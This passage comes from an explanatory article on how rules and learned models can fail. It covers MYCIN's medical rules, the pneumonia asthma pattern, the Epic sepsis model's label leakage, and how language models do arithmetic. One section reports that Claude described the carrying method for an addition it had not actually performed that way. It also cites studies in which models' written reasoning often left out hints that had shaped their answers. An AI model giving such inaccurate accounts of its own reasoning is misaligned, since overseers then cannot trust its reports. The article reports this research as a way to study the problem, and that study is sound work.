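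He later filled in the steps that the rule leaves out:

1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug settles in the growing bones, through a chemical binding process called chelation.
3. The child's teeth become discoloured.
4. This is an undesirable change to the body.
5. The doctor should therefore not give the drug.

Suppose a six-year-old has a dangerous infection and tetracycline is the only available drug likely to work. The rule still forbids it. A doctor who knows the missing steps can see that the rule protects the child's permanent teeth, and that the infection, unlike the drug, might kill the child. Clancey concluded that the doctor may then have to prescribe the drug, deliberately breaking the rule because they understand the assumptions behind it.

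The programmers could have added an exception for life-threatening infections, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand, along with every other exception. The doctor can work out an exception when the need arises, even if nobody has met such a case before.

Knowing the reason for the rule also helps a reader interpret its age limit. Clancey's article gives the limit as 8, but he wrote 7 when he recalled the rule in 1993. A reader can't tell from the rule alone whether the difference matters, but one who knows the steps behind it can ask when a child's permanent teeth finish forming, and can guess that the risk doesn't change suddenly at a particular birthday.

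Understanding a rule doesn't require every detail. Each step in the explanation can be broken down further, and the tetracycline chain soon leads into the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey thought people are satisfied once an explanation reaches something familiar. Most reasons for withholding an antibiotic come down to a change to the body that people already know is undesirable, such as black teeth.

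His other example is a real outbreak of meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area, caused by *Coccidioides*, a fungus that people normally catch in California's San Joaquin Valley. Newspapers reported that freak winds had carried it to the Bay Area. Until then, a patient who hadn't been to the Valley was very unlikely to have the disease, so any rule that relied on travel would have failed during the outbreak. Experts could still make sense of the cases, because the fungus was infecting people in the usual way and only its route to them was new.

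Clancey did not run either example through MYCIN and compare the results with doctors' decisions. But the tetracycline argument doesn't depend on such a test, because reading the rule is enough to show that it makes no exception for a dying child.

### Four kinds of justification

Clancey sorted MYCIN's rules by the kind of argument that would justify them.

| Kind | Example | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|
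| Identification | A rod-shaped, gram-negative organism that cannot grow in oxygen may be *Bacteroides* (0.6) | Members of that group have these properties |
| Cause | Steroids suggest *E. coli* meningitis | A process in the body connects the two |
| World fact | A male patient is not pregnant | Everyday knowledge |
| Domain fact | If the gut absorbs a drug poorly, giving it by mouth is not adequate treatment | Medical definition of "adequate" |

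The kinds differ in what could make a rule fail. A rule that rests on a definition should work in any hospital as long as doctors keep the definition. Some world facts are much less secure. Clancey mentions the assumption that a young man might be a military recruit, and so might live in crowded quarters where disease spreads easily. The assumption would stop being useful if the army gave recruits their own rooms.

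Causal rules also vary in how well anyone understands the cause. Clancey borrowed a three-way division from Szolovits and Pauker: a correlation nobody can explain, a complication where doctors know which condition leads to which but not under what circumstances, and a mechanism they understand well. Most of MYCIN's causal rules were complications. So even if the team had written down everything doctors knew about these rules, a reader could have predicted only some of their failures.

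MYCIN's format hid all these differences. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives the example of a hospital where, by chance, *E. coli* infections have been more common among left-handed people than right-handed people. Written as an if-then rule, that coincidence would look just like the fact that streptomycin can cause deafness.

When Clancey and his colleagues asked doctors to justify rules they believed and followed, the doctors very often couldn't. Others answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't describing steps they normally thought through. Clancey suggested that experience lets doctors skip the steps that are the same for every patient, so they don't need to think about chelation each time a child needs an antibiotic. In some cases, he added, the doctor may never have learned the underlying explanation.

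A rule can also be sound when the reason given for it is false. Teachers had long told medical students that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists later discredited this explanation, but the sign is still useful and the explanation still helps people remember it. Using the explanation to work out when the sign is unreliable would be risky, though.

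### Teaching students from the rules

MYCIN did well in several formal evaluations, including one in which infectious disease experts judged drug choices without knowing which were the program's. The team had first intended to try it on hospital wards but never did, and stopped work on the infectious disease rules in 1978. MYCIN's reliability with ordinary hospital patients is therefore unknown.

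Clancey built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. The team assumed that the rules would be good teaching material because MYCIN solved problems well, but students found the large collection of separate rules hard to remember because nothing explained how they fitted together.

Some rules were also misleading to read. One links alcoholism to certain kinds of meningitis, but only if the patient is over 17. MYCIN's developers added the age condition because they assumed that children aren't alcoholics and wanted to keep the program from asking about it. A student could easily conclude, wrongly, that the risk starts at 18.

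Clancey responded by writing a program that explained MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis. It related each rule to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, the program printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and also weakens the patient's defences.

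He also reorganised MYCIN's knowledge into a new system, NEOMYCIN. This took many hours of discussion with the people who wrote the rules to work out what the rules were for. NEOMYCIN kept medical facts separate from the strategy for using them. It grouped diseases and findings into hierarchies and applied general instructions to them, such as looking into any unusual causes of the suspected disease. It asked whether a patient was a compromised host before it asked about a low white blood cell count, much as a doctor starts with a broad question.

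This made the approach to diagnosis easier to teach but didn't supply the reasons for the rules. Clancey compared NEOMYCIN with several other systems of the time and found that none represented the knowledge that justified its rules. A student could have learned from NEOMYCIN why a question about weakened defences came up at that point, but the system still had no account of how steroids weaken them.

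Clancey considered replacing the rules with a model of how infections develop, but he saw that this would be difficult in practice because doctors can't observe many of the steps. They often work out how an organism entered the body only after they have identified it. He also thought that experts mostly go straight from symptoms to likely diagnoses, and turn to causes when a finding is strange or to check that a diagnosis makes sense.

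### Justifications as design rationales

In the 1970s, Clancey and his colleagues thought of a justification as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. By 1993, he called it a design rationale, usually written after the fact. It helps later readers understand why somebody wrote the rule and how to improve it, but it doesn't prove that the rule is correct. He thought a good rationale should record what went wrong when people used the previous version.

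For the tetracycline rule, such a record might say that an earlier version had recommended the drug for a five-year-old, that a doctor had objected because of the child's teeth, and that the team had chosen the age limit as a rough cut-off. Anyone who later wanted to change the limit would know what to check. (Some software agents now keep similar notes on their own earlier tasks.)

The change makes sense given the glucose story and the doctors who struggled to explain their own rules. If a justification may be incomplete or wrong, it is safer to treat it as open to revision than as a guarantee. But a history of faults can't replace the causal steps, because it covers only problems that somebody has already noticed. A doctor who knows about chelation can anticipate new ones.

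Clancey also came to think that spelling out the reasons can make a program less robust. NEOMYCIN had an instruction to ask general questions before specific ones. If the programmers replaced it with the conditions that justify it, such as a hurried doctor and a rare finding, the program would need to know how rare every finding is and whether the doctor is in a hurry. It would also stop asking general questions first in situations that nobody had listed, even when doing so would have helped.

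He wrote that if he had seen things this way in 1975, he would have started by giving MYCIN to medical students and showing them cases it handled well. He would then have challenged them to find patients in the clinic whose cases it couldn't handle, and to explain why.

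## Pneumonia and sepsis: predictions that depended on how hospitals treated patients

MYCIN's rules came from doctors. By the mid-1990s, programs could instead learn rules from the records of thousands of patients. But hospital records also reflect how doctors treated those patients, so a program can learn the effects of treatment as if they were facts about the disease.

### The asthma rule

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe an earlier large project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients as outpatients, which is cheaper and, for those patients, safer.

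The researchers compared their models by AUC (area under the curve), the same score that Wu and Zhang reported for their face network. Here it measures how often a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one data set, neural networks reached 0.86, while logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each feature, reached 0.77.

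Another program in the project learned if-then rules that people could read. It was less accurate than the networks, but the team noticed that, under one of its rules, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia, but the project's doctors told the team that the pattern in the data was probably real, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average. Asthmatics also tend to seek help sooner, as Caruana (2017) noted in a later talk.

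If the rule learner had found this pattern, the neural networks had surely found it too. The team could have repaired them, for example by removing asthma from the data and retraining them, but decided against using them on patients because nobody could tell what else they had learned. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive treatment, and a network would recommend sending them home. The team chose a logistic regression model instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the negative weight on asthma and change it.

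### Why held-out patients don't reveal the danger

The usual way to test a learned model is to keep some patients out of the training data and check how well the model predicts their outcomes. The asthma rule passes this test because the same hospitals treated these patients in the same way as the patients in the training data.

Suppose that 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, but only 5% of those with asthma, all of whom receive intensive care. A model that predicts a lower risk for asthmatics is then correct on both the training data and the test data. Suppose also that 25% of asthmatics would die if hospitals sent them home instead. Testing the model on more held-out patients could not reveal this, because hospitals sent none of the asthmatics in the data home.

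The model predicts who will die under the usual care, but a doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know who would die without that care. If a hospital followed the model and sent asthmatics home, it would take away the treatment that had made the prediction true. By using the rule, the hospital would change the relation between asthma and death that the model had learned. The doctor who spread typhoid with his unwashed hands caused the outcomes he predicted, whereas these doctors prevented deaths, and the model learned that death was unlikely.

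Whether the rule is reliable therefore depends on what people use it for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired model suits health insurers, who presumably want to know how patients will fare under usual care. The model needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

No hospital could ethically send some asthmatics home at random to measure directly how risky pneumonia is for them without hospital care, so that estimate has to come from medical knowledge.

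### A model with one graph per feature

Two decades after the original project, Caruana and his colleagues returned to one of its data sets, with 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 10.86% had died. They wanted a model that people could read but that was as accurate as the opaque ones. They used a generalised additive model, which has the form

log odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + … + a few terms for pairs of features.

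The odds are the probability of death divided by the probability of survival. Each f is a curve that the program learns from the data, and it can be plotted with the feature on the horizontal axis and the added risk on the vertical axis. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

For example, a baseline risk of 10% corresponds to log odds of about −2.2. In the pneumonia model, being 86 years old adds about 0.35, which raises the risk to about 14%. A temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1, which brings the risk to 30%. A reader can do this sum for any patient and see how much each feature contributed.

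The model had 46 features and 10 terms for pairs of features. On 4,352 held-out patients, its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, an opaque method that combines many decision trees. The neural networks of the 1990s had an AUC about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on the same data, so making the model readable seems to have reduced its accuracy only a little, if at all.

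The graph for asthma again showed a lower predicted risk for patients who had it. Caruana and colleagues describe two ways to correct this. One is to delete the asthma term, which leaves the model's average prediction unchanged because each term averages zero over the training patients. The other is to have an expert redraw the graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

Neither deleting the asthma term nor redrawing it recovers the true risk. Deleting it treats asthmatics like otherwise similar patients, which is still too optimistic if asthma is dangerous. Redrawing it requires a number that can't be estimated from the data. Removing asthma from the data and retraining might not work either, because wheezing is also among the 46 features and the new model could learn part of the same pattern from that.

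In other suspicious graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. Nobody on the original project had noticed these patterns. Patients whose blood urea nitrogen hadn't been measured also had a lower risk, probably because doctors don't usually order that test for someone who looks healthy, so the missing test reflected the doctor's own judgment.

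This is good evidence for Rudin's side of the dispute over accuracy and explanation in medicine, but reading a model has limits. The asthma graph stood out because it sloped the wrong way. If intensive care had removed only half of the extra danger, the graph would have sloped the right way but too gently, and probably nobody would have questioned it. Large models are also harder to check. The same paper's model for predicting which patients will return to hospital within 30 days has more than 4,000 terms, and the researchers looked at only the six most important terms for each of three patients.

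### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body's organs begin to fail. It accounts for about a third of deaths in American hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. In 2018, the medical records company Epic Systems released the Epic Sepsis Model to warn doctors early. The model used logistic regression, trained on 405,000 patient encounters from three health care organisations, and gave each hospital patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Each hospital chose the score that would trigger an alert.

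Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published what they described as its first independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They looked back at 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (about 7%).

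The model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 given in Epic's own documents and earlier reports, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases but still issued alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. It did identify 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics promptly, about 7% of all sepsis patients.

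Epic objected that the researchers had tested a "hypothetical" set-up without the tuning that a hospital should do first. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses should use a higher one. It added that the model would probably have found those 183 patients in real use.

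The objection about the threshold is weak. Michigan Medicine had adopted 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more than 67% of cases, and changing the threshold would not improve the AUC, which is measured across all thresholds. Identifying the 183 patients is a real benefit, but staff would have had to respond to nearly 7,000 alerts to find them, about 38 per patient.

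Epic and the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes, whereas the Michigan team used clinical criteria that also showed when the sepsis began. One of the researchers said in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes were an imprecise definition and not the one that matters to patients. Part of the gap between the two sets of figures may therefore come from counting different cases as successes.

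### How many alerts are true

A nurse who sees an alert wants to know how likely it is that the patient really will develop sepsis. The answer depends on three figures. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that trigger an alert, which was 33% at Michigan. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who trigger none, which was 83%. The third is how common sepsis is. Then

share of alerts that are true = (sensitivity × share with sepsis) ÷ (sensitivity × share with sepsis + (1 − specificity) × share without sepsis).

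At Michigan's rate of sepsis, 664 of every 10,000 hospital stays involve sepsis, and the model raises an alert in 33% of those, or 219. It also raises false alerts in 17% of the other 9,336, or 1,587. About 12% of the alerts are therefore true, which matches the figure Wong and colleagues reported. The table repeats the calculation for two imaginary hospitals where the model has the same sensitivity and specificity.

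| Share of stays with sepsis | True alerts per 10,000 stays | False alerts per 10,000 stays | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 66 | 1,666 | 3.8% |
| 6.6% (Michigan) | 219 | 1,587 | 12.1% |
| 15% | 495 | 1,445 | 25.5% |

Using the same model, staff would check about 26 patients to find one case of sepsis at the hospital where it is rare, compared with about 8 at Michigan.

The calculation assumes that only the patient mix changes, but real hospitals differ in other ways. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the original model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

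Age has a similar effect. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested a revised version of Epic's model on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). Its sensitivity was 62% and its specificity 87.6% over all patients. The fourth column below shows the share of true alerts expected in each age group from those overall figures, and the last column shows the actual share.

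| Age | Share with sepsis | Actual specificity | Expected share of true alerts | Actual share of true alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 99.2% | 3.4% | 22.9% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 91.1% | 12.2% | 15.6% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67.8% | 27.3% | 13.7% |

The expected share of alerts that are correct rises with age, but the actual share falls. Sepsis was ten times as common in the oldest group as in the youngest, but the model also gave false alarms for about a third of the older patients who didn't have it, presumably because many of them had abnormal test results for other reasons. A hospital that knows only its own rate of sepsis and the model's average performance elsewhere can therefore badly misjudge how many of its alerts are correct.

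### Predicting sepsis or predicting the doctor

A sepsis alert is useful only if it comes before the doctor suspects sepsis. Doctors who suspect it order blood cultures and antibiotics, often before the patient meets the formal criteria, and those orders go into the records the model uses. The original Epic model included antibiotics among its cues. A model can therefore score well by assigning a high risk to patients whom doctors are already treating for sepsis, which researchers call label leakage.

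To find out how much a sepsis prediction model depended on doctors' treatment decisions, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined its scores from 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. In about 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used to check for sepsis) before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The researchers measured the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of its later scores.

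| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the criteria and before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors acted, the model's alerts were no better than guessing, because about 5% of them were correct and about 5% of all hospital stays involved sepsis. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist who worked on the study, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the model's data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion" of sepsis.

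The fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the model relied on the orders, because the model also had less information about patients early on. In addition, the method used each patient's highest score before the cut-off. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of arriving, while patients without it typically stayed for more than three days, so they had much longer to reach a high score. This could help explain why the AUC fell slightly below 0.5. The same effect works in the opposite direction in the first row, because patients with sepsis stayed longest of all. Whichever explanation is right, the model gave little useful warning before doctors had begun to act.

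Doctors' decisions affected the pneumonia and sepsis models differently. Intensive care lowered the death rate among asthmatics, so the pneumonia model learned a risk for them that was too low. In contrast, ordering a blood culture doesn't cause or prevent sepsis. The order is a valid sign that the patient may have sepsis, but the doctor who placed it already knows that.

The definition of sepsis depends partly on what doctors do. Under the widely used Sepsis-3 criteria, researchers count an infection as suspected once a doctor has ordered both a culture and antibiotics. A model trained on this definition learns to predict those orders along with the illness, and a patient whose sepsis everyone missed is labeled as not having it. The official start of sepsis can also come later than the point at which doctors would treat it. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from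 clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the official start, so a model could predict that start two hours in advance and still be five hours later than the clinicians' choice.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. Its inputs still include the drugs and procedures a patient has received, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so its predictions could still depend on whether doctors already suspected sepsis.

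Wong, Currey and colleagues ran the largest test so far, reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). They followed 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, including Michigan, after each system had adjusted the new model and put it into use. At each site, they set the threshold so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

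| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before the criteria for sepsis | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before the doctor's first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that were true | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second row matters most because it repeats the kind of check that the original model failed. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers ignored every score after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. When the model was right, its prediction typically came about 1.5 to 7 hours before that order. The model also beat the original version at all four sites.

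Hospitals can't copy each other's thresholds. At Michigan, the model needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37.

There are two reasons for some caution about these figures. First, the study left out patients who met the criteria within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because the model isn't accurate for them. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. Second, the model was issuing alerts during the study. If an alert led a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, those orders could help make the patient count as a sepsis case, making the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no increase in recorded sepsis after the new model was introduced, which suggests this didn't happen often.

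The sepsis model ran in the background at the Boston hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, so doctors never saw its scores and the scores couldn't affect treatment. Its AUC there was 0.86 even without local adjustment. However, that figure comes from the usual method, which gives each patient a single score. This is the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else.

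Because nurses don't know in advance which eight hours will matter, Tuttle and colleagues also went through the stays hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed a recent high score within eight hours. Measured this way, the AUC fell to 0.62 and only about 4% of alerts were correct. Many hospitals silence further alerts for a while after the first. With an eight-hour silence, the AUC was 0.53, probably because an early false alarm often suppressed a later alert that would have been correct.

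Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions and got much better results, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Unlike the Boston hospitals, their four health systems had adjusted the model to local patients, which may explain part of the difference. The two teams also combined the predictions in different ways. Even with the better results, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis in the next 12 hours.

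The revised model therefore seems able to detect some sepsis before doctors act, which the original could not do at Michigan, but most of its alerts are still false. Neither study measured whether the alerts save lives. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

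## Addition and planetary orbits: learned shortcuts compared with known laws

The known rules of arithmetic and planetary motion give the correct answer for every case, including cases that no training set contained, so researchers can compare the rule a model learned with the real one. They could not do this for the pneumonia model, which got the risk for asthmatic patients wrong, because nobody could measure the true risk.

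We also know why the real rules work. Adding in columns and carrying works for numbers of any length because ten of one unit always make one of the next. A model that had learned to carry should be able to add numbers much larger than those it was trained on. One that had learned shortcuts might do just as well on familiar numbers, but we would have no reason to expect the same accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

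### How Llama3-8B does arithmetic

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines whether language models calculate or recall sums from their training data, mainly by studying the inner workings of Meta's Llama3-8B. The model treats any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, the unit in which a language model reads and writes text. Given "226 − 68 =", it reads four tokens and produces the answer in one step, without writing out any working.

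The researchers used activation patching to find the parts of the model that matter. They ran the model on one problem, such as 226 − 68, but replaced the activity of a single part with that part's activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17. If the answer shifted from 158 towards 38, the part carried information that the model was using.

A few parts of the model copied the two numbers and the operation to the end of the prompt. Small units called neurons then computed the answer in the second half of its layers. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for the arithmetic.

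The researchers then plotted how active each of these neurons was for pairs of numbers up to 300. Many plots showed a simple pattern. For example, one neuron was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Most neurons followed four kinds of rules, with a fifth kind for division only.

| Kind of rule | What the neuron responds to | Example |
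|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or result within certain limits | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | A number or result with a certain remainder | The first number leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digits | A number or result with certain digits | The middle digit of the result is 5 |
| Equal numbers | Two identical numbers | In subtraction, supports the answer 0 |

The researchers counted 91% of the important neurons as following at least one such rule. Their standard was fairly lenient, since a neuron could miss up to 40% of the problems its rule covered and still count.

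### Working through 42 + 212

Four of the addition neurons that Nikankin and colleagues describe show how this works for 42 + 212, which is 254.

- A neuron in layer 16 responds when the first number is below 50, so 42 activates it.
- A neuron in layer 17 responds to numbers that leave 2 when divided by 5, as both 42 and 212 do.
- A neuron in layer 31 responds to sums between about 240 and 270, and gives most support to the answers from 250 to 259.
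- Another neuron in layer 31 responds to sums with a middle digit of 6, so it should stay quiet.

The neurons in layers 16 and 17 seem to pass information to later layers. They don't favour any sensible answer themselves. The rough sizes of the two numbers are enough to tell that the total is somewhere near 250, so the range neuron in layer 31 doesn't need the exact sum first.

That neuron supports 253 and 255 about as much as 254, so other neurons have to separate the three. The table shows how three rules of the kinds the researchers found can do this. The strengths are invented, and the real model adds up contributions from many more neurons.

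| Possible answer | Sum is in the 250s | Last digit is 4 | Sum is even | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 254 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 252 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 244 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 253 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

None of the three rules picks out 254, but it gets the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

To check that the neurons produce the answers, the researchers switched some of them off. Without the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%. The other rules partly made up for the loss. Accuracy fell much further when the researchers switched off neurons for several of the rules that applied to a problem. Switching off the same number of neurons for irrelevant rules did far less damage.

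Llama3-8B got 97% of additions right in this range and 84% of multiplications. In a comparison of 50 problems it got right with 50 it got wrong, the wrong ones had, on average, more neurons whose rules covered them. But those neurons gave too little total support to the correct answer. Either some neurons failed to respond to a problem that their rule covered, or they responded but raised the correct answer's score too little.

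If the last-digit neuron in the table fails to respond to 42 + 212, all five even numbers from 250 to 258 tie on 3 points, and some small influence elsewhere determines which one the model gives. The evidence for this explanation is modest, because it comes from only 100 problems and the difference in support was slight.

BERT's failures on HANS came from leaning on one crude cue. Llama3-8B combines many rules that are each unreliable, and the combination is right far more often than any of them could be alone. However, nothing guarantees that the rules will add up to the right answer for a given pair of numbers, and nobody could read off in advance which pairs will fail. (Researchers have since tried to predict a model's errors from its internal activity.)

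### Addition as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe something much more orderly. They tested three models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Inside each model, they found, a number's representation has one part that grows steadily with the number and four parts that behave like dials. The dials go round once every 2, 5, 10 and 100. In mathematical terms, the representation of a number a is close to a weighted combination of

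a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase. To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on each dial.

One example is 36 + 59. On the dial that goes round every 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 36 sits at 216 degrees and 59 at 324 degrees. These add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. On the dial that goes round every 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees. These add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

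The second dial would be enough for this sum if it were perfectly precise. But a small error would change the answer, because its neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, compared with 36 degrees for the last digits on the first dial. The steadily growing part is also useful because it distinguishes numbers such as 95 and 195, which have the same position on every dial.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix formula by replacing a model's actual activity for a number with values calculated from the formula. In GPT-J, the calculated values raised the correct answer's score by 7.2 with only nine terms, compared with 8.3 for the original activity and 3.1 for a nine-term polynomial. They also traced the sum through GPT-J's layers. Some parts of the model bring the two numbers to the end of the prompt, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

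They could not find the rotation itself. A model could add two angles using the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

and they think that the models do something like this, but they were unable to isolate the calculation. They also accept that rotation may be one of several methods that a model uses together. The evidence was weaker for Llama3.1-8B, which is the closest of the three to the model that Nikankin and colleagues mainly studied.

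### Where the two accounts agree

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Suppose a neuron's activity peaks at 2, 7, 12, 17 and so on. Nikankin and colleagues would say it follows a remainder rule, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would call it a wave with a period of 5, and both descriptions fit. Both teams also found that a small share of the neurons does most of the computation, and that the models combine information about a number's size with information about its remainders. Neither found a model that carries digits or has stored every sum.

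They differ over how the models combine the pieces. The trigonometric identity holds for all angles, so a model that used it could add any pair of numbers it can represent precisely enough. A collection of separate rules would work only for the pairs those rules cover. Nobody has isolated the step that produces the sum, so it is still unclear how much of the models' accuracy depends on a general method.

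Even a general method needs a good representation of the numbers. GPT-J got 80.5% of sums right when Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers below 100 and added instructions to the prompt. In the tests by Nikankin and colleagues, with numbers up to 300 and no instructions, it got 23% right. The instructions account for some of this gap, but GPT-J also represents numbers differently from 100 upwards, whereas carrying digits works the same way on either side of 100.

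Both studies used models that represent an entire number as one token. Models that split numbers into separate digits, such as Google's Gemma 2, must do at least part of the addition in another way.

### What Claude did and what it said it did

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), found that the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly splits the task of adding 36 and 59 between separate paths. One path estimated the rough size of the sum. Another produced the last digit, having in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95.

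This works because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the rough path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95. The method would fail if the rough path couldn't narrow the sum to a range of ten. That range is about 10% of a sum near 95 but about 0.1% of a sum near 9,500, so the estimate for the larger sum would have to be a hundred times more precise.

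When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, but the researchers found no sign in their tracing that Claude had used it. Anthropic suggested that the model had learned to explain sums from explanations written by people but had to develop its own way of doing them.

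A user who believed this explanation would expect Claude to add twenty-digit numbers as reliably as two-digit ones, but the method Claude used gives no reason to expect this. However, Claude gave the explanation after it had answered. If a model writes out the columns and carried digits first, it can use them to reach its answer, and the written method may then be the one it really used.

A model's written reasoning can still leave out things that influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

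There is also some evidence that models can report on their own workings. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It therefore failed most of the time at a task whose answers are much easier to check than a description of how it adds. For now, a model's account of its method still needs to be tested against its behaviour.

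### A model trained on orbits

Early in the seventeenth century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. His ellipses predicted where a planet would be but not why. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law for the force between two bodies,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The ellipses follow from this law, and it also covers cases that Kepler's ellipses don't, such as a spacecraft that swings past Jupiter on its way to Saturn.

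In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and turned each into a list of positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next position.

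On solar systems it had not seen before, the model's average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming each planet stays where it is. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

### Testing for Newton's law

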